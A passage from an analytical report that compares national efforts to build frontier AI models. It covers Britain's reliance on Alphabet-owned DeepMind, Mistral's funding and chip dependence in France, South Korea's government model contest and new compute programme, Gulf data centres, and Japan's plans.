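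Kavukcuoglu, the new leader, had spent 13 years at DeepMind, but he had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View during the previous year. Constantin notes that oversight of Gemini moved with him.

People disagree about the reasons. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the "big picture", and he had reportedly been handing over daily duties for a year. Axios also mentions employee complaints, the departure of several top researchers and a months-long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Staff in London wondered whether Google was completing a transfer of power to California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Several engineers described such a transfer in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), though a Google spokesperson disputed their account.

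Anonymous employees in the middle of an upheaval are not the most reliable sources on their employer's motives, but nobody disputes the new reporting line. The person in charge of Gemini works in California and reports to an executive there. Google didn't need Britain's permission for this change, because replacing the head of a subsidiary involves no sale or merger.

### Which country gets the credit?

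Statistics on British AI vary so much because DeepMind is based in London but owned by Google. The table shows how two of the most widely used sources treat DeepMind's models.

| Source | Country or organisation credited |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability table, models from before the merger | Britain |
| Epoch AI's capability table, Gemini models (end of 2025) | Britain and the United States |
| Epoch AI's summary of the frontier since 2023 | United States |
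| Stanford's tally by organisation | Google |
| Stanford's national count for 2025 | One model for Britain, from any developer |

Epoch AI published the summary and a version of the capability table on the same page, but the two are inconsistent about Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model at the time. The summary makes sense only if the model is assigned to a country by its developer's American owner rather than by the developer's London address.

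Before the merger, credit was easier to assign. The capability table that Epoch AI published at the end of 2025 lists DeepMind's Gopher, from 8 December 2021, as solely British. Gopher scored 104, higher than any earlier model in the table, which nominally put Britain first in the world. Five days later, Google's American researchers published GLaM, which scored 109. Even Britain's brief lead is uncertain, because Gopher's confidence interval runs from 82 to 110.

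Britain's rank depends heavily on the rule for assigning models to countries. In the first version of its count for 2025, Stanford HAI credited Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models. If all 12 had counted as British, Britain would have ranked third in the world, behind China with 30 and ahead of South Korea with five. That would be too generous, since many of the people who build Gemini work in California.

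### What could Britain control in a dispute?

If Alphabet closed its London laboratory, or the American government ordered the company to stop supplying Gemini to Britain, British ministers would have some influence over the people and buildings but very little over the model.

Many of DeepMind's researchers live in London with their families, and some would probably prefer to stay. Ministers could offer them visas, research money and public computing time. They could also limit non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a period after leaving. DeepMind has reportedly used these clauses for some of its staff in Britain, where courts enforce reasonable ones. California generally doesn't allow them. But the government can't make researchers work for a British company, and American companies already have offices in London. OpenAI opened its first office abroad there in 2023.

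The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives British ministers their strongest legal power, which is to block or attach conditions to acquisitions that threaten national security. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government beforehand. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company, and ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a factory in Wales that it had already bought.

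The act applies to changes of control completed since November 2020, so it doesn't cover the DeepMind sale, which happened more than six years earlier. It would give ministers a say if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind. It might also cover a transfer of valuable British research to another company, but Alphabet may have little need for a formal transfer because it can already use DeepMind's work. Ministers can't use the act to force an owner to keep a laboratory open or share a model with Britain.

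Parliament could go further and pass a new law. In April 2025 it passed one in a single day, giving ministers control of the Chinese-owned steelworks at Scunthorpe, whose owner was planning to close the blast furnaces. A similar law would give the government less control over DeepMind, because researchers can leave and blast furnaces can't. The government could take over DeepMind's offices, equipment and employment contracts, but the researchers could resign and Alphabet could cut off their access to its systems within minutes.

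Gemini's weights are files on Alphabet's computers. Officials who somehow obtained a copy in Britain would have a model designed to run on Google's chips and software, without Google's engineers to maintain it. Within a year, the copy would have fallen almost as far behind the frontier as the best French model was in the summer of 2026.

Britain's influence over Alphabet is mostly useful for bargaining before a dispute begins. Alphabet wants to recruit in London, sell to British public services and keep good relations with British regulators, so it has good reasons to treat Britain well. Those reasons would matter less if Washington gave the company a direct order.

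### Britain's plans for companies of its own

British governments have been inconsistent about funding public computing. Rishi Sunak's government promised about £1.3 billion for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and other AI computing. Labour shelved the plans in August 2024, soon after taking office, saying the money had never been budgeted. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

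In January 2025 British ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Its 50 recommendations included special zones for data centres and a new unit, later named Sovereign AI, to help build British companies in important parts of the industry. The plan also called for public AI computing to grow at least 20-fold by 2030.

That target falls short of the recent growth in the world's AI computing power. A 20-fold increase over five years is about 1.8 times a year, while the world's total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would increase almost 400-fold in five years, and the share held by Britain's public machines would fall by about 95 per cent even if the government met its target.

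Britain's best public machine for AI is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 at a cost of about £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast in training as an H100. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the whole machine would need:

- about three days to train DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022
- about 11 days for South Korea's A.X K1, from 2025
- about seven years for xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025.

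In practice it would take longer, because many research groups share the machine. Isambard-AI is a very good resource for university scientists and could support a modest national model, but it's far too small for frontier training.

The Sovereign AI unit is an investment fund. UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* gives its size as £500 million and offers start-ups up to a million hours of computing on AI chips. Its investments start at £1 million, and the same website gives the upper limit as both £10 million and £20 million. At the same speed per chip, a million chip-hours would have covered about 70 per cent of A.X K1's pretraining, while Grok 4 would have needed about 350 million. The fund is clearly meant for companies that are starting out or need a specialised model, since a frontier developer would use up a million chip-hours in a few days.

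Most of the investments that ministers announced in the second half of 2026 fit that description. In August the fund backed a chip start-up, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). In November it added:

- Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, as described in Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)
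- Fractile, a developer of AI chips with offices in Bristol and London, covered in Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)
- Agon, a defence company, the subject of Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

These may all be sensible investments, but none of the four companies is a general-purpose model developer.

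The British government has put more money into hardware. In June 2026 it announced £1.1 billion for the chip industry and a strategy for sovereign computing (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). According to *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026), the aim was to make Britain a world power in AI hardware.

In September, British technology executives asked for much more in an open letter, which called for £20 billion of investment in sovereign AI and warned that Britain could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The following month's Budget contained a little over £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Even with the June package and the original Sovereign AI fund, that is less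 than an eighth of what the executives wanted.

Much of the Budget money was for security rather than for building AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. The Sovereign AI fund received an extra £60 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times the fund's increase.

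This spending suggests that ministers want Britain to be good at testing AI and designing some of its hardware, and have largely accepted that other countries will make the leading models. That's a reasonable choice for the money available. The AI Security Institute already tests American models, an influence few other governments have.

Private investors have made a larger investment in British research. In early 2026 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left the company to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. It reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. Silver wants to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience and depend much less on human writing. If that works, Ineffable could avoid some of the disadvantages of starting late, but nobody has yet shown that this approach can produce a general-purpose model. Most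 of the money came from abroad, so the company might one day raise the same questions of ownership as DeepMind.

### Mistral's fast start

Mistral is also connected to DeepMind through its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who worked for DeepMind in Paris and helped develop Chinchilla. In April 2023 he founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta's Paris laboratory. Two American companies had therefore trained the founders of France's leading AI developer.

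The founders raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. They released a small open-weight model in September and a stronger one, Mixtral 8x7B, in December. Each layer of Mixtral has eight groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only two of them for any token, so the model needs much less computation than its full size suggests. Mixtral was about level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in the scores Epoch AI published at the end of 2025.

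Mistral came closest to the leaders over the following year. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large and described it as second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could rent online. The later scores roughly support this claim, with Mistral Large at 120.9 and the original GPT-4 at 125.8. But GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and within days Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored higher than both.

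An updated Mistral Large 2 reached 128.3 in November 2024, five months after an American model had clearly passed that level. Mistral, a French company with a small fraction of the leaders' money, was then about as close to them as Chinese developers were in the summer of 2026. Its lag grew to eight months in May 2025 and 13 months in April 2026.

Mistral had its early success in 2023 and 2024, when a small team could get close to the frontier with good data and an efficient design. Leading developers then began spending far more on post-training and on models that reason at length before answering, and Mistral had fewer chips for both. Its founders were still capable researchers, so a lack of computing power is a more likely reason for the widening gap than a lack of ideas.

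### Who owns Mistral and supplies its chips

In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, contributed €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by the South Korean electronics company Samsung. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral called this the largest equity round ever for a European technology company.

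Mistral's investors are international. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, set up by the European Commission, co-led the 2026 round. The French state bank Bpifrance and the government of Luxembourg also took part, as did Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm, funds managed by BlackRock and several of the best-known American venture capital firms.

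None of the new investors could have bought control of Mistral in that round, because together they paid €3 billion for less than 15 per cent of a company worth more than €21 billion. An investor from outside Europe would also need approval from French ministers to take control of Mistral or to pass 25 per cent of its voting rights, because French law requires it for companies in critical technologies such as AI. Britain had no equivalent power when Google bought DeepMind.

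Mistral remains much smaller than the leaders. According to press reports in early 2026, its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was around $400 million. That was far above the forecast for 2025, but only 4% of what OpenAI had reached by mid-2025. The €3 billion from Mistral's latest round equals about six days of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

For its first two years Mistral mainly rented computing power. In June 2025 it announced a data centre south of Paris with plans for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and in early 2026 it announced a €1.2 billion project in Sweden. If each Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100, the planned French site would need ten to eleven months to do as much computing as went into training Grok 4, even if Mistral used the whole site for that one model and served no customers from it. By then,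 that amount of computing would be far behind the frontier.

Mistral's chips are still American. ASML and Samsung are very important to the chip industry, and Samsung is one of the few makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, but neither can give Mistral a substitute for Nvidia's processors in the near future. Nvidia is also a shareholder, which may help Mistral get chips in a shortage but would not help if the American government refused an export licence.

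### What the French state has done

France has supported Mistral more as a customer, investor and political ally than by directly funding the development of its models. Bpifrance owns shares in the company, and the armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its products. In late 2023, France also joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral at the time and argued publicly against such rules, which led critics to accuse the company of having too much influence.

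In March 2024, an expert commission told President Macron that France should spend €5 billion a year on AI for five years. The state hasn't spent on that scale. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, but nearly all of it was private money, including pledges of €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. Bpifrance separately promised up to €10 billion by 2029.

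Most of these pledges are for data centres, so they could greatly increase the computing power on French territory without giving a French developer control of it. One large project does include Mistral, which plans to build a campus near Paris with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX. The campus could eventually use 1.4 gigawatts of power, but construction will take years, and Mistral would be one of four partners.

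France's best advantage is electricity. Its nuclear power stations helped it export about 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, an average of roughly 10 gigawatts. That's about a third of what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. France couldn't divert all of this electricity at once, because its neighbours rely on it and new data centres need grid connections. But France has less need than Britain to build power stations before adding data centres.

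The French state's own AI computing is modest. Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris, received 1,456 Nvidia H100s in its latest big upgrade, about a quarter as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI has. France is relying on a private company to build its most useful machines for frontier training. Britain has a better public machine but no British-owned company comparable to Mistral.

### Is Mistral still trying to reach the frontier?

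Mistral is arguably the strongest independent developer outside the United States and China, judged as a company. It trains its own general-purpose models, has kept releasing new ones for three years, and sells them in many countries. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls Mistral the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the two leaders. The essay's author helped compile the CNAS index of government-backed AI projects. In the index's January 2026 data, six of the model projects used Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

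Mistral's models may not be the best, though. South Korea's Motif 3 outscored every French model in the summer of 2026, and the published scores don't show whether Mistral's newer Large 4 has overtaken it. Mistral's advantage is its money, customers and data centres.

Critics could reply that Mistral is no longer really competing at the frontier. The company says the main question in its early period was who could build the most powerful model, whereas customers now ask how to use AI without giving up control. It offers them models they can run and modify themselves, private computing, and staff to help with installation. Its customers include Airbus, HSBC and ASML. Two of the four recent models it promoted on its website that September were specialised for reading documents and producing speech.

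Many customers would rather have a model they control than the one with the highest benchmark score. A bank with confidential records, for example, may prefer a model that runs on its own computers and that no foreign supplier can withdraw. Mistral can make good money from such customers while staying a year behind the best models, especially in Europe, where American rivals can't easily offer the same independence.

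Mistral faces competition even in this market. In the CNAS data, no new government-backed model project chose Mistral as its base between February and the end of 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen gained one every quarter. European governments increasingly trained models from scratch. Consensus Drift adds that Mistral's cloud business with governments kept growing and that Morocco has since chosen it to help develop models in Arabic and Amazigh. So governments may be turning to Mistral less for free models and more for services. But the numbers are very small, so a few contracts could reverse the trend.

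Mistral denies that it has to choose between serving customers and doing frontier research. It promises in its announcement that the new money will significantly expand frontier research, and the title refers to making sovereign, open-weight AI "the technology frontier". Revenue from customers can also pay for training, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the two goals compete for the same chips. Mistral rents computing power to customers, and it can't train models on the chips it rents out. It doesn't publish the share of its computing power that goes to training each new model, which would be the best evidence of its priorities. Its results so far suggest that it wants to stay reasonably close to the frontier and has found a business that doesn't depend on reaching it.

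### The three tests applied

| Test | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | At or near the frontier if DeepMind counts, but no recent British-owned model on Epoch AI's index | More than a year behind in the summer of 2026, with a stronger model since |
| Scale | Only through Alphabet | Several generations of models, all well below frontier spending |
| Independence | No, because Alphabet controls DeepMind | Largely, but with American chips |

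Britain passes the capability test only if DeepMind is counted, but Google owns DeepMind, so Britain then fails the independence test. Without DeepMind, Britain still has a strong base for a middle power, including excellent researchers, a respected testing institute, a good public supercomputer and some well-funded start-ups, but it has no established developer of general-purpose models.

France does better than Britain on independence. No foreign company owns Mistral, and ministers could probably block a takeover. If the United States cut off chip sales, Mistral could keep using the chips in its own data centres, and customers who had downloaded its models could keep running them. Mistral would quickly fall behind without new chips, but a foreign government would find it harder to shut down Mistral than to make Alphabet withdraw Gemini.

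France's biggest problem is scale. Mistral's entire latest funding round would pay for one or perhaps two leading training runs at mid-2026 costs, with little left for experiments, salaries or serving customers. If costs keep growing as fast as they have, the same money might not cover one run in 2027. To keep up, Mistral would need to raise a record sum every year, or find much cheaper methods and keep them from its rivals, which is hard for a company that publishes its models.

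So neither country is a peer competitor now. France has the better company to build on, but Britain has more people who know how to build a frontier model. Britain's position could change faster if many of them left for British-owned companies, as Silver did. Those companies would still need years of funding on a scale that no British investor or government has yet offered, and they would find it most easily in the United States.

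## Could South Korea, the Gulf states or another country become third?

South Korea has the best claim to third place. Several Korean-owned companies train large general-purpose models, and in the summer of 2026 the best of these was roughly four months behind China's best. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can spend more on data centres, but American companies will use most of the chips. Japan, India, Canada, Israel and Russia also have developers, but they all have far less computing power than the leaders.

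### South Korea's contest

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry set up a contest to develop models that could rival American and Chinese ones. It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which grew out of a games company. The ministry tests the teams' latest models at each stage and drops the weakest.

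Naver and NC AI were eliminated from South Korea's sovereign model project in January 2026 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif Technologies, a small start-up, then won a vacant place in an extra selection round but lost it in August. The ministry expects to choose two finalists from the remaining three teams in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

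The main prize for getting through a round is computing power. The ministry promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. An official valued six months' rental at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). That implies each team gets 1,000 chips, at just under $7 per chip-hour, because sharing them among the three teams would put the price at an implausible $20.

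This is generous support for a start-up but very little for a frontier developer. If a B200 does 2.5 times as much work as an H100, 1,000 B200s running for six months could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if a team used all of this to train one model, the total would be less than Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4, released in 2023.

### What counts as home-built

The contest rules require teams to train their models from scratch, though they may use published designs and methods. This rule caused a public dispute in January 2026.

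A rival executive accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, because some parameters in the two models looked very similar. These parameters control how the network rescales numbers between layers, and they can look similar in unrelated models. Upstage invited outsiders to inspect its training records and earlier versions of the model, and the executive apologised.

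The complaint against Naver had more substance. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Naver model that handles text and images. Critics found that the component for reading images came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver confirmed this but argued that the rest was its own. The ministry decided that using the component's trained parameters broke the independence requirement. NC AI was eliminated because of its low score.

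LG built its second model by "upcycling", which means enlarging an earlier model and continuing to train it, according to *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026). The earlier model was also LG's, so the new one used no foreign parameters. The rule concerns who trained the parameters, and it doesn't require a team to start over with each model.

It also allows considerable foreign help. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch using DeepSeek's method for handling long documents. Much of its English training text came from collections compiled by Nvidia, and other developers' open-weight models generated some of the rest. If every foreign supplier withdrew, the company could still use and improve this model, which matters most for independence, but its next model would be harder to build.

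### A.X K1 and its successor

SK Telecom built its first entry, A.X K1, with a consortium that included the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and two leading universities. The group had about four months to build the 519-billion-parameter model.

According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the engineers planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200s for about 75 days and expected each chip to perform 384 trillion useful operations a second. In early tests, each performed only 95 trillion. A.X K1 consists of many groups of parameters spread across different chips, and the network connecting them was too slow for the engineers' first way of dividing the work. Dividing it differently raised each chip's speed to 261 trillion, and two smaller changes raised it to 302 trillion.

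That was still about a fifth below the plan, so SK Telecom increased the number of chips to 1,536 several days into training and finished pretraining in about 73 days. The company released the model with open weights under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially.

A.X K1 had mixed results against DeepSeek-V3.1. It scored 89.8 to DeepSeek's 88.4 on a mathematics competition and also did better on one of the main tests of Korean knowledge. But on a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 36.0 to DeepSeek's 53.3. SK Telecom attributed the model's weaker results mainly to having less computing power.

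The second model, A.X K2, had 688 billion parameters, but SK Telecom planned to train it on only 512 of the newer B200 chips for about 70 days. It used the same number of parameters for each token as A.X K1 but trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, 15 per cent fewer, so its training took slightly less computation. The team had gathered 16.2 trillion tokens of possible training data but didn't have enough computing power to use all of it.

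A.X K2 nonetheless performed much better, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. SK Telecom credits better data selection, and it also trained the model more on programming and on using other software. This is real progress in method, but leading developers were also improving their methods while using more computing power for each new generation.

### Why the best Korean model lost

In the second round, the ministry eliminated Motif 3, the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. The table combines the contest scores in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) with the model sizes in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026).

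| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Benchmarks, out of 40 | Experts, out of 35 | Users, out of 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 billion (33 billion) | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Solar Open2 (Upstage) | 250 billion (15 billion) | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 billion (37 billion) | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | 314 billion (13 billion) | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

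Artificial Analysis's index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a Korean government agency's tests for the other 15. The ministry seems to have divided each index score by four. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 on the index and received 8.8 points, while Motif 3 scored 47 and received 11.9. Motif's large lead in measured capability therefore earned it about three points more than SK Telecom, but it scored five points lower in the user evaluation alone.

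The contest did little to reward getting closer to the frontier. If Motif 3 had matched the 57 scored by China's Kimi K3 and its other marks had stayed the same, its total would have been about 68, and it would still have come last, though a model that good would probably also have impressed the expert and user panels more.

There had also been complaints that teams were training their models for the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, so the complaints didn't affect the scores.

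The ministry had reasonable grounds for its choice. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had shown outstanding technology but was weaker on usability and applicability. SK Telecom already used its model in large commercial services, and Upstage was adding its model to the web portal Daum and working with the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. Motif's licence, by contrast, required written permission for any commercial use. A government that wants Korean companies and offices to use Korean AI might well prefer the other three.

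Developers downloaded A.X K2 about 135,000 times in 30 days from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *SKT, 독파모 13만 다운로드로 확산 선도…업스테이지·모티프 순* (박, 2026). Downloads are a weak measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and a company needs only one copy to serve all its customers.

### LG's models

LG AI Research won the first round and has taken the most direct approach to catching up. Its K-EXAONE models grew from 236 billion parameters to 750 billion in about seven months. The results were modest at first, with LG's average score on 24 benchmarks rising from 63.3 to 70.1, according to *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026).

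Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head, said small models alone couldn't close the gap with the biggest technology companies. He described the slow improvement as a stage LG had to go through, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026).

In November LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of the same model. LG said a combined score for 24 measures had risen by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, according to *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026). This can't be the same average as before, because a 70 per cent increase would take it to 119 out of 100. LG must have changed the tests or how it combined them.

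LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 scored about the same as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on tests of software development (59.2 to 58.4) and office automation (74.6 to 74.9). LG ran these tests itself and didn't compare the model with Kimi K3. If independent testers get similar results, LG has improved a great deal since August. LG aims to finish what it calls a frontier-class model in January 2027.

LG is also selling models for narrower industrial jobs. LG says one of them, which analyses tables of numbers, can cut the time factories need to adjust to a model change by 85 per cent (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*). This is probably a better business for a manufacturing group than competing with ChatGPT, and it doesn't require a frontier model.

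### A bigger Korean programme

The South Korean government has recognised that the contest is too small to produce a frontier model. In September the science ministry announced a separate project costing 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The project is due to start in March 2027.

Most of the money for South Korea's planned frontier AI project, 3.9 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that participating companies must match the government's investment. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, so success would mean catching up with China, which is in second place.

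The budget works out to about $290,000 per chip, so it must cover more than the chips, perhaps buildings and several years of electricity. If each Rubin chip does five times as much work as an H100, the 10,000 chips could repeat A.X K1's training in little more than a day. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than nine months. Private money could double the number of chips and halve that time, but the leaders will have trained much larger models by the time South Korea has its chips running.

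The new project is still the most serious attempt by any government outside the United States and China to pay for frontier training. It is large enough to test whether Korean teams lack mainly chips or also experience. Concentrating the chips in one team would also help, because the contest has divided scarce computing power among three to five teams, which encourages competition but makes each training run smaller. Lee reports that the division of work between the two programmes is still unclear, though the older one is to focus more on industrial uses.

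South Korea also has unusually strong companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, which gives South Korea some influence over American suppliers and enough income to invest for many years. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to the government and four Korean business groups. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they would provide about a third of the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

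A much larger national plan, announced in June 2026, would put $880 billion into chip factories, data centres and robots (Dina 2026, *South Korea AI investment*). The planned data centres would draw 18.4 gigawatts, more than 60 per cent of what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Construction on that scale would take many years, and the companies involved could use much of the capacity for their own factories and customers. For now, computing power remains South Korea's weakest input.

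### Models from the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates trained a large model before South Korea's contest began. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as A.X K1 took two years later.

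The institute could have built larger models as chips improved, but it chose to make smaller ones. Its Falcon 3 models, from late 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, from 2025, had 34 billion. These models are useful to people who want to run them on cheap hardware, but the institute was no longer trying to reach the frontier with them.

Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, has since built larger models in a series called K2, which is unrelated to SK Telecom's A.X K2 or Moonshot's Kimi. K2 Think, released in September 2025, had 32 billion parameters and was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it wouldn't have qualified for South Korea's contest. K2-V2, released that December, would have qualified because the university trained it from scratch. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

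The UAE has put more computation into a single model than SK Telecom has, with weaker results. Its weakest input is probably skilled people, since it recruits most of its researchers from abroad and has no long-established technology companies like LG or Samsung to employ them.

Saudi Arabia started later. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which was founded in May 2025 to build data centres and models. Humain's chat service uses ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model with 34 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. ALLaM is far behind the frontier, though Humain may do well with Arabic speakers, whom the leading developers have served less well than English speakers.

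### Who controls the Gulf's data centres?

The Gulf states' best claim to third place is their ability to build data centres quickly. They have cheap energy, plenty of land and governments that can approve a project in weeks. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Its first big project, Stargate UAE, is planned to have 1 gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

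Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, which is much smaller and already in use, has a similar division of roles. According to CNAS, the local government sponsors it and keeps its data within the emirate, and a G42 subsidiary provides the infrastructure. Oracle runs the cloud, which is meant for public services and regulated industries such as banking. CNAS found no detailed rules on who may use it.

Humain has announced plans for as much as 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2034. Its early customers are also mostly American. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to a 500-megawatt data centre there, and Amazon plans a large site in Riyadh.

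American law limits how many advanced chips the UAE and Saudi Arabia can buy. Under a preliminary deal reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting conditions.

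Each chip has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so either company could use those 35,000 chips to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months. Neither Mistral nor any team in South Korea's contest had nearly as much computing power in 2026. In principle, then, Washington has licensed enough chips for the Gulf to train a model close to the frontier of mid-2025.

### Does hosting American chips make a country a peer?

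Supporters of the Gulf strategy can make a good case that it does, at least over time. Local engineers learn to run very large systems, much as China's technology industry learned a great deal from foreign companies that set up factories and laboratories there. Rent from American tenants can pay for chips that local companies own. An American company that has spent billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi also has a reason to argue against cutting the UAE off.

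The comparison with China has limits, because China also had millions of engineers, a huge home market, and companies that could copy and improve on what they learned. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and most of the staff in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh won't be designing models, since OpenAI and xAI do that work elsewhere.

The UAE couldn't simply seize the chips in a dispute either. If it sent soldiers to the building, the American operator could lock the software and remove the models remotely. Nvidia would stop supplying parts, Washington would refuse further licences, and the chips would lose much of their value within a few years. American pressure already worked on G42 in 2023 and 2024, when the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

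CNAS argues that national data centres reduce a country's reliance on American cloud companies but not on American chips, and finds it hard to imagine a government computing project outside China that avoids American technology altogether. This applies to South Korea too, but Korean companies own their models and train them with their own staff, so they would lose less in a dispute.

Hosting therefore helps with scale only for the chips a local developer can use, and it does little for independence. The computing power that goes into models like K2 is a better measure of the UAE's progress than the total on Emirati territory, which mostly reflects the plans of American companies.

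### Japan, India, Canada and Israel

Japan has plenty of money and a strong position in chipmaking materials and equipment, and its government has been one of the two biggest disclosed investors in sovereign AI. But its models have been small by comparison. In late 2024 the National Institute of Informatics completed LLM-jp-3, a 172-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens. That took about as much computation as A.X K1 did a year later.

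In late 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion to $7 billion) over five years on a new national developer, which would aim to build a trillion-parameter model. That is more than South Korea's new programme, but over a longer period. Japan most lacks companies willing to make frontier training their main business. SoftBank, its most ambitious AI investor, has put more than $30 billion into OpenAI.

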